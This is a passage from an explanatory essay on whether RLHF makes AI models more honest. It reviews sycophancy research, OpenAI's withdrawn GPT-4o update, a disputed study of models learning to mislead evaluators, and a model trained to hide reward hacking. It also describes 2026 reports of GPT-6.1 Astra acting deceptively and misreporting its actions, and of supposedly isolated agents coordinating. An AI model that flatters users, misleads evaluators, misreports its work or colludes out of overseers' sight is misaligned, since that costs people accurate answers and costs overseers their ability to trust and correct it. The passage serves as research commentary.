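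The helper can mislead the second node without planning to, because it is rewarded at the first level. But if labelers prefer the honest reply in 60% of comparisons, then by the same calculation training reduces the false reply from 50% to 12%, and a majority of three would be false only about 4% of the time. Whether RLHF makes a helper more or less honest therefore depends heavily on which reply labelers tend to prefer.

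### Inability, flattery and deception

A helper might give the false reply about the lake because it lacks the skill to read the lab's table. Or it might read the table correctly when the question is neutral, but call every sample clean when the mayor says he hopes to open the beach. This kind of flattery is called sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. To deceive deliberately, the helper would have to detect that a sample is missing and hide it to bring about some result, such as a higher score.

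An experiment can separate flattery from lack of skill by changing only what the user claims to believe. To show deception, researchers also need evidence of what the model treats as true and what the false statement achieves for it. They might find, for example, that the model mentions the tenth sample when someone is likely to check the lab's report and omits it otherwise. A misleading reply alone does not show whether the cause was flattery, lack of skill or deception.

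### Assistants that repeat a user's mistake

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, they attributed well-known poems to the wrong poets and asked each assistant to analyze them. The assistants could identify the real poets when asked, but they often repeated the user's mistake, for instance discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath. These errors are good evidence of flattery because lack of knowledge cannot explain them.

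The assistants also gave in to mild pressure. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user added that they were "really not sure".

To find out whether human feedback was responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of the comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair of replies for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which reply the workers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that a reply would be chosen, but people also preferred truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

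Training also had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often as the number of candidates grew. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised training probably contributed.

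The reward model did worst on misconceptions that are hard to recognize. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user to corrections that explained the error. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

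In a further test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each prompt. For the hardest misconceptions, none of the replies was truthful about 25% of the time, so even a judge that always preferred truthful replies would have had to choose a sycophantic one. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, which means that in roughly half of these cases it did so when a truthful reply was available. A node that selects among its helpers' replies in this way could therefore report a wrong answer even when a helper had given the right one.

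### Which way people lean

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias toward agreeing with users in several public reward models. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

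The researchers then had a reward model choose the best of a growing number of replies. The chosen replies became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as one would expect from the lake example. This also means the reward model scored truth above agreement on most of these prompts, even though the researchers had picked them to put the two in conflict. A model trained with RLHF was nevertheless more sycophantic overall than the version trained only by supervised learning.

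Counting how often people prefer agreement can be misleading, because the average reward depends on how strong each preference is. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in each of nine pairs, but choose the correction 95% of the time in a tenth. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to about 1.8 and the strong one counts for 2.9 in the other direction, so the reward model favors correction on average. This is reassuring only while training is gentle, because stronger optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, and one unusually persuasive falsehood may then matter more than the average.

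In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question whether people generally favor flattery. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to grade replies in three sets of human comparisons, after checking that its grades matched people's about 92% of the time. The three sets were Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors to a public website; HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had also used; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

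| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference in points | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. But when a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, the preferred reply was much more likely to be the agreeable one. In Community Alignment, people slightly favored the less agreeable reply. The two datasets differed in their instructions, people and questions, so any of these could explain the difference.

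One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena visitors judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more biased when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because raters like having their own mistaken beliefs confirmed. If so, the book project was fairly safe from this bias, since its labelers judged summaries of other people's novels and had few opinions of their own for a model to confirm. They could still reward a summary for sounding more certain than the passage justified.

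Replacing the human labeler with a model does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rewards from an automated judge whose grading instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played these values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Well-meant grading instructions can therefore encourage flattery, but the experiment does not measure how often this happens in practice.

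They also tested 14 models with information about the user added to the prompt. A profile that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training. In HCH, a helper needs some idea of what the person above wants, but it may also learn from that information what the person hopes to hear.

### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal,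 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive ratings. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophantic behavior clearly went against OpenAI's written rules for its models.

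This explanation is OpenAI's own, published a few days after the withdrawal without measurements of each change's effect. It fits Christiano and colleagues' 2018 warning about systems that maximize users' reported satisfaction. But it also supports the case for RLHF, because OpenAI said another reward signal had been restraining the flattery. The episode provides no evidence that the model deliberately deceived anyone.

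### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn to make wrong answers look right to people who only wanted the correct one. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

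| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

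After RLHF, approval rose but correctness barely changed. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the incorrect program the model had written before RLHF passed 58.3%.

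The story results look much weaker after a later examination of the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model had never seen the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. The model being trained saw only short extracts, and they estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The original researchers told them that limited information was part of a realistic design, but the original paper had not mentioned this limit.

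Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the story experiment. They gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they brought back the short extracts and the uninformed reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say the original problem had disappeared even in this setup, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But chance is 50% with two answer choices, so a model that starts at 49% has little room to get worse.

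Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also found that the programming experiment had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They don't dispute that approval can reward misleading output. Their result suggests that when both the judge and the model can see the evidence, giving the right answer may be the easiest way to earn approval.

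The original design is a poor model of ordinary RLHF, but it partly resembles the upper levels of the book summarizer, where labelers could not consult the novel. The two versions of the story experiment therefore give a reason to let a node see the source text.

Neither version shows that a model intended to mislead. A model that had not seen the relevant part of a story could only guess, and it learned to defend its guesses well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the programs written after RLHF. The detector may have been poor, or the model may not have internally represented its programs as wrong, in which case the errors were not deliberate.

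Researchers can deliberately build a clearer case of deception. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. Because it was trained to behave this way, it is useful for testing detection methods. It shows that a language model can combine the two behaviors, but it is not evidence of how often ordinary feedback training produces them.

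### Rewarding accurate reports

One direct remedy is to reward models for correct answers. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this, their models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The people who trained CriticGPT could similarly check its critiques against deliberately inserted bugs. But amplification trees are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows in advance.

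Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction that lowers the reward when a reply endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing this behavior while changing the rest of the result as little as possible. In the lake example, a penalty of 0.41 on the false reply would cancel the reward gap and keep the model at its initial 50%. Deciding when to apply the penalty is difficult because someone has to know that the belief is false and recognize agreement even when the reply only hints at it.

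OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the quality of the answer. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. In the confession, the model reports whether it followed its instructions, where it took shortcuts and what it was unsure about. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. A model that writes a poor answer can therefore still earn a reward by admitting it.

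In the lake example, a helper might earn approval for saying that all the samples were clean, then earn a separate reward for admitting that it had left one out. The second node would benefit only if the confession went up the tree with the reply. The method addresses flattery and concealment better than lack of skill, since a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed. It also needs a judge that can tell an honest confession from a false one, which should be easier when checking whether the model broke a specific instruction than when checking whether a long argument is sound.

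Recent models provide some evidence that training can improve behavior, although the evidence comes from a company testing its own product. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within the limits of a task. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. OpenAI had changed the pretraining data as well as the grading during reinforcement learning, so the improvement cannot be attributed to feedback alone. It also acknowledges that the results are harder to interpret because a model may detect that it is being tested.

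### From narrow helpers to agents

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own actions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. A month earlier, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated and acted together.

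AI agents can use outside tools and keep working on a task after giving a reply, which the helpers of 2021 and 2022 could not do. An agent may take many steps toward a goal, and a person may then rely on its account of what it did. To check that account, the person needs an independent record of the agent's actions.

The 2026 incidents are therefore weak evidence that a narrow summarizer would hide anything. Press reports on GPT-6.1 also do not show why it gave inaccurate accounts, which could include errors as well as attempts to look successful or avoid correction. OpenAI still regards feedback as part of the solution. It planned to look for the cause and to use more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

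The early helpers' good behavior is equally weak evidence about agents, because the early studies gave their models almost no chance to fail in the ways that most worried Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018. An HCH tree also assumes that each copy receives only the questions and replies sent to it. If agents can exchange messages outside the tree, three matching replies may not be independent, and a critic may have communicated with the model whose answer it is supposed to check.
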